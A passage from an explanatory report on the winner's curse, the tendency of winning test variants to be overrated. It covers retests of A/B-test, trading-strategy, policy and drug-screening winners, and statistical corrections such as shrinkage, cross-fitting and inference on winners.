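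The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) explains that Braun and Schwartz object mainly to presenting platform test results as if they came from balanced experiments. An ordinary platform test can help an advertiser choose what to run next on the same platform with the same settings, but it cannot establish which message is more persuasive.

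Even for the first purpose, the test may favour the wrong advertisement. Burtch and colleagues point out that Meta's A/B tests count only purchases that Meta links to someone having seen the advertisement, and do not establish which version causes more sales. When Meta launched Advantage+ for shops, it reported that the cost per purchase in 15 A/B tests was 12% lower than in advertisers' usual campaigns (quoted by Rijo). If those tests counted purchases the same way, part of the saving could have come from finding people who were about to buy anyway.

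### What advertisers complain about

Some advertisers worry that automation will improve their results without teaching them anything. *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a November column by Liz DeAngelis, a managing director at the advertising agency Brainlabs. Agencies traditionally change one element, such as the opening line or the product photo, and apply what they learn to later campaigns and other channels. DeAngelis argues that if Meta keeps altering advertisements without an approval process or a detailed record of the changes, an agency may learn only that "Meta found something that worked".

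The column is evidence of a concern, but it contains no campaign data to show how often the problem occurs. DeAngelis still considers Meta's image generator, Muse Image, worth trying once it reaches Advantage+, but recommends starting with a small part of a campaign and making a clear comparison.

An advertisement can also win clicks while sounding wrong for the brand. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AdLlama focuses on performance, and that following an advertiser's instructions about tone would require additional objectives. In their test, advertisers had to select each variation before it could run, so they could reject unsuitable text. An advertiser who lets the platform change advertisements automatically loses that check unless the platform asks for approval.

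Automation can also remove controls that help advertisers avoid paying for sales they would have made anyway. Meta used to let advertisers cap how much of a shopping campaign's budget went to existing customers, who would often buy without seeing an advertisement. According to Rijo's guide to Advantage+, the new campaign structure has no equivalent. Advertisers can still use a lift test to measure whether the whole campaign causes extra sales, but by Lewis and Rao's figures, a large retailer would typically need millions of people in the test to get a useful answer.

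## What happened when winners were tested again

A firm can learn how much of a winner's lead was luck by testing the winner again on different people. If nobody selects on the second result, that result is right on average, so the average drop between the two tests equals the average amount by which the first result was too high. This holds only if nothing else changes between the tests, and the season, the customers or the competition may change.

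### Product features

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, avoided this problem by taking both tests from the same experiment. They randomly split the users in each of 1,026 A/B tests run by one product team into two halves, so each half was a complete test of the same change on the same days. They selected the 168 tests in which the first half showed an effect on user engagement with a p-value below 0.1. If none of the changes had any effect, about 103 tests would have met this threshold by chance.

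In the second half, the effects of the selected changes were on average closer to zero, whether the first half had shown a gain or a loss. Changed conditions cannot explain this, because both halves ran at the same time. Deng and colleagues show the shrinkage in a graph but give no average. It was greater in smaller experiments, but it also appeared in those with more than 20 million users. The largest effects shrank least, which suggests that a few changes really were much better than the rest. Each half had half the data, so the team's full tests would have overstated the winners' effects by less.

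Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use 167 tests that Meta later repeated with the same change and a new sample. Each test had about 940 randomised units, some of which may have been groups of users or advertisers. The two estimates of a change's relative effect differed by an average of 0.13 percentage points. That figure includes the noise in the second test, so it doesn't measure how much the first test overstated the effect. Mudd and colleagues don't report the average effect in each round or how Meta chose the 167 tests. They do find that estimates pulled towards zero came closer to the second results.

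The largest drop on retesting was in the effect of rounded buttons. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55% (p = 0.037) in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three commercial websites in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025).

| Test | Size | Measured gain in clicks | p-value |
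|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| First repeat | 2.8 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Second repeat | 2.2 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Third repeat | 1.9 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

With 919 visits and a click rate of about 7%, a gain had to reach roughly 50% to be statistically significant. So if the true effect was below 1%, any significant gain from that test would have been far too high. To detect a 2% gain with 80% power, the original test would have needed more than 520,000 users for each version.

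Differences between the websites could explain some of the drop, but hardly a drop this large. Kohavi and colleagues picked this result for retesting because they found it implausible, so it is weak evidence of how far a typical winner falls. Before the new results were available, they asked practitioners to guess the effect. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten A/B tests, the median guess was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. People with experience may know how large a gain usually is, even though the practitioners in Dooskin's study could not pick the winners of A/B tests.

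The same project then tested other popular design ideas. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight tests of four ideas, with a median of 2.4 million users. One idea was a buy button that stays on screen while the visitor scrolls. According to a plan in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's register of trials, this button had raised purchases by 3.6% across 14 tests. Another plan in the registry mentions a 2.8% gain from removing the box for coupon codes.

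All eight new estimates were substantially smaller than the earlier ones. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce two or more significant gains in eight tests less than 2% of the time, so at least one of the ideas probably has some benefit on some sites. The researchers think many of the earlier estimates probably came from tests that were too small. But the comparison isn't exact, because the new tests measured clicks and items added to the cart rather than purchases, which even millions of users were too few to measure precisely.

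### Adding up many wins

Firms often add up the measured gains of everything they launched in a year. Each winner's score tends to be too high, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that this bias can persist even with an infinite number of experiments.

If a firm tests 250 changes whose true effects average zero and vary as much as the noise, h is 0.5. If it launches only the statistically significant gains, it will launch about 21 changes, and their real total gain will be half the measured total. Kohavi and colleagues report a broadly similar record for Airbnb's search team, whose 250 experiments over 18 months improved conversion by 6% in total, with an average gain of 0.3% per success. If that 6% is a sum of measured gains and h was 0.5, the real improvement was about 3%.

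Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction for such totals at Airbnb. It estimates how much selecting significant results inflates the total. Deng and colleagues note that it does not correct the estimate for any single feature.

A firm can measure the combined effect of its launches directly with a holdout group. It keeps a small random share of users on the old version while everyone else gets each new feature, then compares the two groups. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* describes how most product teams on Facebook's main app hold out 1% to 5% of users for six months, measure the combined effect, then start again with a new group.

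Small firms can rarely use a holdout group to measure the combined gain precisely enough. If a company with a million users and a 4% conversion rate holds out 2% of its users, the 95% confidence interval for the combined gain extends about 7% either way. A true gain of 6% would be hard to distinguish from zero. To narrow the interval to 1% either way, the holdout group alone would need about 920,000 people.

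A holdout result can fall below the summed gains for reasons other than luck. Some features lose their appeal once the novelty wears off, and others work less well together than separately. Eppo, which sells testing software, says that unexpected interactions between features rarely cause a large gap.

The nearest case with AI-generated candidates is Ash, a mental-health chatbot. *SAGE* describes how AI agents read Ash's conversations and wrote new versions of its instructions, which the company then tested on users for about 48 hours. In each of eight rounds, the company compared one to three new versions with the current one. It adopted the version with the largest measured gain in next-day retention (the share of users who return the following day) if that version passed safety checks.

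Seven of the eight rounds produced a new version. Their measured gains compound to 29.4%, but the researchers' correction for selection reduces this to 13.2%. Much of the corrected gain depends on the researchers' estimate that the average AI-written version raised retention by 1.02%. That estimate comes from only 19 noisy results and has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. If the true average were zero, the same correction would leave a total gain of about 8%.

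Retention among all users rose by 13.7% over the same period. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because the app was also changing in other ways. They could have measured the cumulative gain by keeping a holdout group on the original instructions throughout.

### Trading strategies

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. It takes almost no effort to run, so a firm can try thousands of variants on the same history. *Backtest overfitting* means choosing or adjusting a strategy until it fits chance patterns in that history.

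*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) studied 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. It measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of cash, divided by the volatility of its returns. According to LeCompte's summary in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading between 2005 and 2015. The typical strategy's ratio fell by 73%.

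According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the researchers chose the 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000 because they had enough data. The number of variants the banks discarded before selling these strategies is unknown. Luck alone could explain the drop if each bank had picked the best of about 250 equally good variants using ten years of prices. Markets also changed during the live period, which included the 2008 financial crisis. But the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their ratio than the simplest ones, and complex strategies give a bank more settings to tune.

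The number of variants a firm can safely try depends on how much history it has. A worthless strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio, measured over y years, has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N worthless strategies will therefore show a ratio of about k(N)/√y. To keep that below 1 on average, the firm needs

years of data > k(N)²

Bailey's resulting limits are seven variants for two years of daily data and 45 for five years. By the same formula, a firm would need about ten and a half years of daily data to test 1,000 variants and about 24 years to test a million. Closely similar variants count as fewer, as near-duplicate emails do.

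An overfitted strategy can do worse than a random one. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) shows that when past returns affect later ones, overfitting leads to negative expected returns on later data, rather than zero. Selecting more strongly on past performance then lowers later returns. For example, if prices that have risen unusually far tend to fall back, a strategy chosen because it held the shares that rose most will hold them during the fall.

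Setting aside part of the history gives less protection than it would in an email test. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, regard such holdouts as unreliable for investments because an analyst usually knows what happened in the reserved years and can try again if the strategy fails there. Their alternative is to divide the history into blocks, pick the best strategy on half of them, rank it against the rest on the other half, and repeat this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half of the strategies on the blocks not used to pick it.

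*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading strategies written by users of Quantopian, an online platform for amateur and professional traders. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Strategies whose writers had run more backtests showed a larger gap between backtested and later performance, which is what overfitting would produce.

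The 2.5% figure may understate how useful backtests are, because the later results were noisy too. Some strategies had only six months of later results, and a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard deviation of about 1.4 from luck alone. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of one, even backtests that revealed those ratios exactly would have explained only a third of the variation in six-month results.

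The evidence on AI traders still comes mostly from backtests. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested published methods in which language models decide when to buy and sell. The advantages reported earlier shrank considerably when the methods were tested on two decades of data and more than 100 securities. A language model's training data may also cover the test period, so only prices from after its training give a clean second test.

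### Public policies

In the 1980s researchers tested a job-training programme called JOBSTART in 13 American cities. MIT News recounts that it had little benefit in 12 of them, but that after a few years participants in San Jose earned about $6,500 a year more than comparable people. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose approach in another 12 cities and did not find the same gains.

San Jose was the best of 13 results, so some of its lead was probably luck. The new sites may also have had weaker results because they copied the program poorly. In a 2005 report, the research organisation MDRC, which evaluated the new sites, judged that only four had followed the original model closely. But even these four did not raise young people's employment and earnings overall. The job market had also changed since the 1980s, and people in the comparison group had more training available elsewhere.

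Academic journals select results as well. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares published trials of nudges, such as reminder letters and simpler forms, with 126 trials by two American "nudge units" that run such trials for governments. The units' trials covered 23 million people, and the paper includes every trial, whatever its result. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

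This comparison involves different nudges, so it isn't a retest of the same winners. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the gap comes from journals' preference for significant results, which has a larger effect when trials are small, and that most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. Someone who took the 8.7 points as a forecast would have blamed poor implementation for a shortfall whose main causes were in place before implementation began.

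Sometimes the winner is a good choice even though its score is too high. Milkman and colleagues tested 19 text messages encouraging flu vaccination on 47,306 patients of two American health systems in 2020. The messages raised vaccination by about 5% on average, and the best one, which said that a shot was reserved for the patient, raised it by about 11%. If the patients were split evenly and all the messages worked equally well, the best would still have appeared to raise it by 9% or 10%. But in another experiment, with 22 messages and almost 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers, the winning message said a flu shot was "waiting for you". The similar winners suggest that this idea is better than most, though perhaps by much less than the first experiment indicated.

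### Molecules

Drug researchers choose among the largest sets of candidates. In virtual screening, a computer program scores how well each molecule in a digital library should fit a target protein, and chemists make and test a few of the top scorers. These libraries have grown from millions of molecules to billions.

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* that the best scores improve steadily with the logarithm of library size. Larger libraries also contain more of the rare molecules that score well because of a flaw in the scoring program, and these can crowd the top of the ranking. This is the same problem as the tracking fault in the email example, but with billions of candidates. The flaws differ from protein to protein, but the researchers found that simple checks, such as rescoring the top molecules with a different method, can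 remove many of the false hits.

Laboratory tests have since shown that larger libraries can still be worthwhile. For *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), Liu, Mailhot and colleagues screened 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme and tested 1,521 of them. In an earlier screen of 99 million, researchers had tested only 44. The larger screen had twice the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that worked) and found stronger inhibitors. Molecules with better scores were also more likely to work.

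Some of the improvement might come from differences in how the teams chose molecules for testing. The earlier hit rate is also uncertain, since Liu and colleagues found that rates varied widely in samples of a few dozen molecules and stabilized only when samples included several hundred.

### Why some winners held up

The table compares the cases with two estimates on similar scales.

| Case | Second estimate as a share of the first | Most likely main cause of the gap |
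|---|---|---|
| Rounded buttons | 0.3% to 1.3% | Sampling noise in a very small test |
| Nudges in journals and government trials | 16% | Selection of significant results from small trials |
| Banks' trading strategies | About 26% | Overfitting, with changed markets as a second cause |
| AI-written chatbot instructions | 45%, after a correction but no retest | Sampling noise |

These shares show that an impressive result from a small test is a poor forecast. They can't be used to rank the fields by reliability, because researchers chose the cases in different ways. Winners held up better when the first test was large or the true differences were large, as with the biggest effects in the split A/B tests. Only those split tests fully separate luck from changed conditions. A firm could do the same for its own products by splitting each test in half and retesting the selected options a few months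 later. The drop between halves would measure luck, and any further drop would point to changed conditions.

Most of these retests could not detect metric error, because they used the same metric twice. For example, an email with a misleading subject line will win on opens again in the second test. Virtual screening is the clearest exception, since the second measurement is a laboratory test instead of another computer score. It is also the field where researchers have most clearly identified candidates that score well because of flaws in the scoring method.

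Most direct evidence on AI-generated candidates comes from tasks with fixed questions, such as those Hu and Tang used, where retesting is easy. There is little from live products. The estimate for Ash relies on a statistical correction, and the 45% lead of Meta's best AI-written email comes from the campaign used to select it. Luck in a live test does not depend on who wrote the candidate, so AI-written winners should fall as far on a retest as human-written ones when N and h are the same. A second test on the same metric a week later could not show whether AI-written winners also lose their appeal faster or exploit the metric more often.

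## Correcting a winner's estimate and deciding whether to adopt it

By the time a retest shows that a firm overrated a winner, the firm has usually adopted it and put its score into a budget. To avoid this, the firm has to decide at the end of the first test what the winner is worth and which candidate to adopt. Most corrections improve only the estimate. If the meal-kit company lowers its forecast for the winning email by half a point, the forecast improves but the company still sends the same email.

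### Overstatement and regret

Berman and colleagues link the two problems with an identity:

(winner's score − winner's true value) − (winner's score − best candidate's true value) = regret

The first bracket is the overstatement. The second is the difference between the winner's score and the true value of the best candidate, which may not be the winner. The score cancels out, leaving the regret, which is the best candidate's true value minus the winner's.

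In the test of ten emails with 2,500 recipients each, luck and true click rates vary equally. In the units used before (one unit is 0.39 percentage points), the winner scores 2.18 above the average email, but its true click rate is only 1.09 above average. The best of the ten has a true click rate 1.54 above average. The winner's score therefore overstates its own true rate by 1.09 and exceeds the best email's true rate by 0.64. The regret, which is the gap between the true rates of the best email and the winner, is 0.45.

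If the company lowers its forecast to 1.09, the forecast is right for the email it adopted but 0.45 too low for the best one. No single forecast can be right for both emails unless the regret is zero. For a revenue forecast, the company needs the value of the email it will send. To decide whether to test the same ten emails further, it also needs to know how much better the best one might be.

### Testing the winner again

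The most reliable correction is to send the winner and the current email to a new random group and use only the new result. This needs no assumptions about how the emails' true rates vary, but it takes more time and recipients.

Deng, Li and Guo (2014), in *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation*, recommend correcting the first test's result for selection and averaging it with the second test's result. If both tests are the same size and the corrected first estimate's mean squared error is less than three times the second's, even an equal-weight average has a smaller mean squared error than the second result alone.

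The top scorer among ten equally good emails barely meets this condition without correction, with a ratio of 2.7. Even so, the average of its two results would be 0.3 percentage points too high. That bias may be tolerable in one forecast, but it accumulates when a firm adds many forecasts together.

The second test can include people from the first, as long as the company assigns everyone to groups again. Deng, Li and Guo show that the two results are then almost uncorrelated. Even for a 10% effect, which is very large for an online test, the correlation is at most about 0.01. In one of their simulations, with ten equally good new versions, combining the data from both tests detected the improvement 81% of the time, compared with 68% for the second test alone.

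### Splitting the data from one test

A company that cannot run a second test can split the recipients of the first, using one half to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value. The estimate is right on average for the email picked, but picking with only half the data lowers the winner's average true value, from 1.09 to 0.89 in the ten-email example.

The same thing happens with only two versions. If the true gap between them equals one standard error of the measured difference, the company picks the worse one 16% of the time using all the data and 24% of the time using half.

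Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the data. The company picks a winner on each half, scores it on the other half, and averages the two scores. It can still adopt the email that did best overall, but the two halves may have different winners, and neither may be the email it adopts. In the example, the cross-fitting estimate averages 0.89, slightly below the adopted email's value of 1.09.

### Resampling with the bootstrap

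The bootstrap estimates the overstatement in the winner's score by repeating the selection on resampled data. A computer draws recipients at random from the original records, allowing repeats, to make a new sample of the same size. It finds the winning email in that sample and records how far its score exceeds the same email's score in the original data. After many repetitions, the computer subtracts the average excess from the original winner's score.

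The bootstrap usually corrects too little. In the artificial samples, the original scores stand in for the true values, but they vary more because they already contain luck. This makes the differences between emails look larger than they are, and luck look less important. When all ten emails are equally good, the bootstrap removes about 71% of the overstatement on average.

Drawing smaller artificial samples increases the correction, but there is no established rule for how small to make them. Berman and colleagues found that very small samples lowered the estimate too far.

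The table compares the average estimates for the winner of the ten-email test, whose true value averages 1.09.

| Method | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Winner's own score | 2.18 |
| Bootstrap | 1.29 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.89 |
| Fresh test | 1.09 |
| Shrinkage with the correct h | 1.09 |

### Allowing for the fact that the email won

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winner's estimate for the fact that an email wins only if its score is higher than the runner-up's. When the scores are independent, the method treats the winner's score as a draw from a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. It estimates the winner's true value as the one that would make the observed score the median of that truncated curve. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever email wins.

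The method needs the scores, their standard errors and the exact selection rule, but no assumptions about how good emails usually are. If the winner scores 4.9% and the runner-up 4.4%, the corrected estimate for the winner is about 4.8%. If the runner-up instead scores 4.8%, the estimate drops to about 3.9%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7% to 5.5%, even though a click rate can't be negative. The interval is wide because a narrow win is consistent with a low true rate and a lot of luck.

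Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method. It starts with intervals wide enough to contain all the candidates' true values at once in nearly every test, then keeps the winner's estimate within the winner's interval. With the version Berman and colleagues tested, the interval in the second example could not go below about 3.5%.

The hybrid method gives up part of the original guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the method's intervals contain the true value 95% of the time across all tests, but not necessarily across the tests that a particular email wins. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the method also assumes normally distributed errors whose variances and correlations the firm knows or can estimate. This assumption is reasonable for clicks in a large test but less so for a few large purchases.

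A firm can also plan for the correction before it selects, by adding some randomness to the choice of winner. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. They report that it gives shorter intervals than existing methods, with choices almost as good as picking the top scorers.

### Shrinking the score towards the average

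Shrinkage adjusts a candidate's score using information about the other candidates. Under the normal model, the estimated true value of a candidate that scores y is m + h(y − m), where m is the average true value and h is the shrinkage factor, s²/(s² + e²). Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the noise. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate m and s² from data. For example, if ten measured click rates have a standard deviation of 0.55 points and the noise has one of 0.39, the true rates have a standard deviation of about √(0.55² − 0.39²) = 0.39 points, so h is about one half.

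When the company knows m and h, shrinkage is more accurate than a fresh test of the same size. In the ten-email example, shrinkage has a typical error of 0.71 units, compared with 1.00 for a fresh test of 2,500 recipients. Combining the two reduces the typical error to 0.58.

Ten emails are too few to estimate h well. The true h in the example is 0.5, but estimates from a single set of ten would commonly range from 0.05 to 0.66. With 100 emails, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.56. Deng and colleagues say that empirical Bayes methods typically need at least 50 to 100 past A/B tests. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to using many tests to improve the estimate for each one.

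A new product has no such history. For this case, Deng and colleagues suggest multiplying the measured gain by an upper limit on the probability that the effect is real:

odds of a real effect ≤ prior odds / (2.72 × p × ln(1/p))

Here p is the p-value. If staff believe that one change in eight has any effect, the prior odds of an effect are 1 to 7. The corrected estimate is then at most 26% of the measured gain when the p-value is 0.05, and at most 88% when it is 0.001.

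Shrinkage can also correct for metric error, which a fresh test of clicks cannot do. In the earlier example, a quarter of the variance in long-run click rates reflected differences in profit, and h was one half, so a lead of one unit in measured clicks predicts a lead of only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 units in profit. The company needs profit figures from many past emails to calculate this.

In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied shrinkage to the measured gains of features that passed a standard launch rule in Amazon's 2023 A/B tests. The corrected total gain was 41.3% of the uncorrected total. The correction also changed which teams appeared most successful. One product group's share of the total fell by about half, while another's rose by about 40%. A firm that funds teams according to measured gains could therefore be funding the wrong ones.

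Kessler did not retest the features, so the accuracy of the 41.3% figure depends on the assumptions behind it. In simulations based on Amazon's tests, shrinkage was more biased than no correction only when the firm underestimated the standard deviation of true effects by more than half.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If candidates have equally precise scores and come from the same source, shrinkage preserves their order, so the top scorer remains the best choice. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others, as with the emails sent to 25,000 and 250 recipients. If true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 5 with a noise variance of 4 shrinks to 5 × 1/5 = 1.0, while a score of 4 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks to 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2.

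The correction can also change the ranking when candidates come from different sources. The copywriter's emails had an average true click rate of 4.0%, and the language model's averaged 3.4%. If the copywriter's best email scores 4.8%, the model's best scores 5.0%, and h is one half for both, the corrected estimates are 4.4% for the copywriter's email and 4.2% for the model's.

### Why Meta's method spares extreme results

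Uniform shrinkage multiplies all equally precise gains by the same factor h, so it subtracts the most from the largest ones. This is a mistake if a few changes really are far better than the rest. The table shows results from simulations in which Deng and colleagues estimated the correction from 100 past tests, then measured the typical error among results with p-values below 0.01. Their own method allows each effect to be zero, ordinary or exceptionally large.

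| True effects | No correction | Uniform shrinkage | Method allowing large effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.17 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Half zero, the rest fat-tailed | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.34 |
| 90% zero, the rest fat-tailed | 1.94 | 3.73 | 1.64 |

When most changes do nothing and a few have very large effects, uniform shrinkage nearly doubles the error.

Mudd and colleagues deal with this at Meta by giving each test its own shrinkage factor. For a measured gain of y, their hybrid shrinkage replaces s² with

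v = (y² + s²)/4

and multiplies y by v/(v + e²). A larger measured gain makes v larger, so the method keeps more of it. With s and e both equal to one, the estimates are:

| Measured gain | Uniform shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Luck almost never produces a gain ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so a gain that large must be mostly real.

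On the 167 tests that Meta repeated, the mean absolute difference between the first estimate and the second result was 0.1280 percentage points without correction, 0.1121 with uniform shrinkage and 0.1012 with hybrid shrinkage. Hybrid shrinkage reduced the error by 21%. It is probably somewhat more accurate than this suggests, because noise in the second result adds to all three figures.

Hybrid shrinkage is less suitable for choosing one winner from a very large set. The best of 1,000 equally good drafts leads the average by 3.24 standard deviations of noise through luck alone, but the method never subtracts more than one, so about 2.3 would remain in the forecast. It would also leave a false gain from a serious tracking fault almost unchanged, since it corrects a faulty measurement the same way as a real breakthrough. A firm should check an extreme result for errors before relying on this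 method.

### When a Bayesian estimate needs no further correction

Shrinkage already accounts for selection if the company's assumptions about the candidates are right, even though the calculation doesn't use the number of candidates or the fact that one of them won.

Suppose emails scoring 5.0% have an average true rate of 4.5%. If the company adopts every email that scores above 4.8%, it adopts all of those that scored 5.0%, so their average true rate is still 4.5%. The same holds if it adopts only the email with the highest score, as in the normal model.

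Mudd and colleagues prove the general result for cases where each test involves a new change whose true effect comes from the distribution the firm has assumed, and where selection depends only on the measured results. They contrast this with testing one change several times and using only the tests it passed. Suppose a company tests an email with an average true rate of 4.0% five times, on 2,500 recipients each time, and keeps only the best result. That result averages 4.45%, and shrinking it halfway toward 4.0% still gives 4.23%. The company should instead combine the results of all five tests.

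Selecting on a second metric can also make the correction less accurate. If the company adopts an email only when both clicks and retention improve, the retention result may be evidence about the true click rate, and an estimate based on clicks alone ignores it. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, uniform shrinkage reduced the estimates too far when the effects on the two metrics were strongly correlated.

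For AI-generated candidates, the assumed distribution is probably the weakest part of the correction. A company that used its copywriter's record to judge the language model's email in the earlier example would estimate 4.5% instead of 4.2%. The company should estimate m and s² from the model's own drafts, including those it rejected, and update them when the model or its instructions change.

### Which correction suits which aim

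Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulations and found that none was best for every aim. In their simulation matched to Optimizely's tests, the best methods were:

| Aim | Best method |
|---|---|
| A forecast that is right on average | Cross-fitting, with shrinkage and the bootstrap more competitive as the number of arms grew |
| A small typical error | Shrinkage with few arms, the bootstrap with more |
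| Intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time | Empirical likelihood |
| Low regret | Choosing the highest score from all the data |

The proposed empirical likelihood method calculates intervals from the data without assuming a normal distribution. It uses a different cut-off when the leading candidates are too close to separate.

They also recommend no correction when the gap between two versions is at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, but that advice comes from simulated tests with only 20 to 100 people. The need for correction depends on the gap relative to its standard error. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is hard to detect with 50 people per version but unmistakable with 5,000. In the simulation matched to Optimizely, the gap between the two best versions was only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, so corrections were still useful.

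The aim also affects how a firm should divide its traffic. To find the better of two new versions, it needs plenty of data on both, but to estimate the winner's effect precisely, it should give more traffic to the likely winner. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, combine the two goals by minimising

gap² × (chance of choosing the worse version) + variance of the winner's corrected estimate

When the gap is small, choosing the worse version does little harm, so this formula puts more weight on a precise estimate. A larger gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but less likely.

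### How large a measured gain to require

A firm that already has a working product needs to know whether the winner beats it. Suppose that proposed changes have an average true effect of m compared with the current version, with a variance of s², and that the firm measures each effect with a noise variance of e². The estimated true gain for a measured gain of y is

(s² × y + e² × m) / (s² + e²)

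This is positive only if s² × y is greater than −m × e². If switching is free, the firm should therefore adopt the change when

measured gain > −m × e²/s²

With m = −0.5, e² = 4 and s² = 1, the threshold is 2. A noisier test or a worse average proposal raises it, and a wider spread of true effects lowers it. If the average proposal is as good as the current version, the threshold is zero.

The formula does not include the number of candidates, so a firm that tests 1,000 drafts instead of ten needs a higher threshold only if the extra drafts are worse on average, vary less in quality or leave less traffic for each test.

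Many firms instead require statistical significance at the 5% level, which here means a measured gain above 3.92. The table compares three rules for 1,000 separate website changes whose gains add up.

| Rule | Share adopted | Total measured gain | Total true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt any measured gain | 41% | 664 | −32 |
| Adopt gains above 2 | 13% | 412 | 30 |
| Adopt gains above 3.92 | 2.4% | 114 | 13 |

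The loosest rule has by far the highest measured total, but it makes the website worse. Requiring significance avoids that loss but gives up more than half the possible gain. But the 5% rule is not always too strict. If the average proposal had an effect of −2, the right threshold would be 8.

Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about Amazon's supply chain. They found that launching changes based on significance at the 5% level was far from optimal, and that the company should use its own data to set its launch rule.

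In an example like this one, a firm that is unsure of m should lean towards a low estimate. If it assumes that m is 0 when m is actually −0.5, it adopts every measured gain and loses 32 units. If it assumes −1, its threshold is 4 and it still gains about 12 units. The significance rule is therefore a reasonable default for a firm with little history, even though a better rule exists.

Switching often costs something too. If a change has to gain at least c to pay for itself, the threshold becomes

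c + (c − m) × e²/s²

With c = 0.5 in the same example, the measured gain required for adoption rises from 2 to 4.5. It rises by much more than 0.5 because each extra unit of measured gain adds only a fifth of a unit to the expected true gain.

### Choosing with the next test in mind

A corrected estimate may show that the winner isn't worth adopting, but it doesn't supply a better candidate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) addresses this problem for policies that assign different treatments to different people, such as the meal-kit company's discounts. The usual approach picks the policy with the highest predicted gain and then checks it on held-out data. A policy that differs greatly from past practice often fails that check because few past customers received the discounts it would assign.

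The method accounts for both the predicted gain and the chance that the held-out data will confirm it. The policy most likely to pass this test makes modest changes to people's chances of receiving each discount. The changes are larger where the predicted difference between treatments is large and outcomes are not too noisy, and close to zero where outcomes are very noisy.

Beyond that point, a firm can aim for a larger gain only by accepting a lower chance of confirming it. Weighing this trade-off is useful when managers insist on a significant result before changing a policy. A firm willing to act on the best estimate would give up some expected profit by choosing the policy that is easier to confirm.

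### Many small tests or a few large ones

Experts disagree about whether firms should run many small tests or a few large ones. Kohavi recommends stricter thresholds and repeated tests, and the rounded-button result shows how misleading a small test can be. But Sudijono and colleagues calculated that Netflix should run far more tests with far fewer users in each.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, argue that a firm should run a few large tests if most of its gains come from typical ideas. If most come from rare, unpredictable successes, they argue that it should instead try many ideas in small tests and keep only those that do extremely well.

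The table shows how much this can matter. A firm divides a fixed amount of traffic equally among its ideas, adopts those with a positive estimated gain, and adds up their true gains. The noise variance is 1 with 100 ideas and grows in proportion to the number of ideas. In both columns, the average idea has an effect of −1 and the standard deviation of true effects is 1. The effects are normally distributed in one column. In the other, one idea in 1,000 gains about 31 and the rest lose about 1.

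| Ideas tested | Total gain, normal effects | Total gain, rare huge successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 31 |
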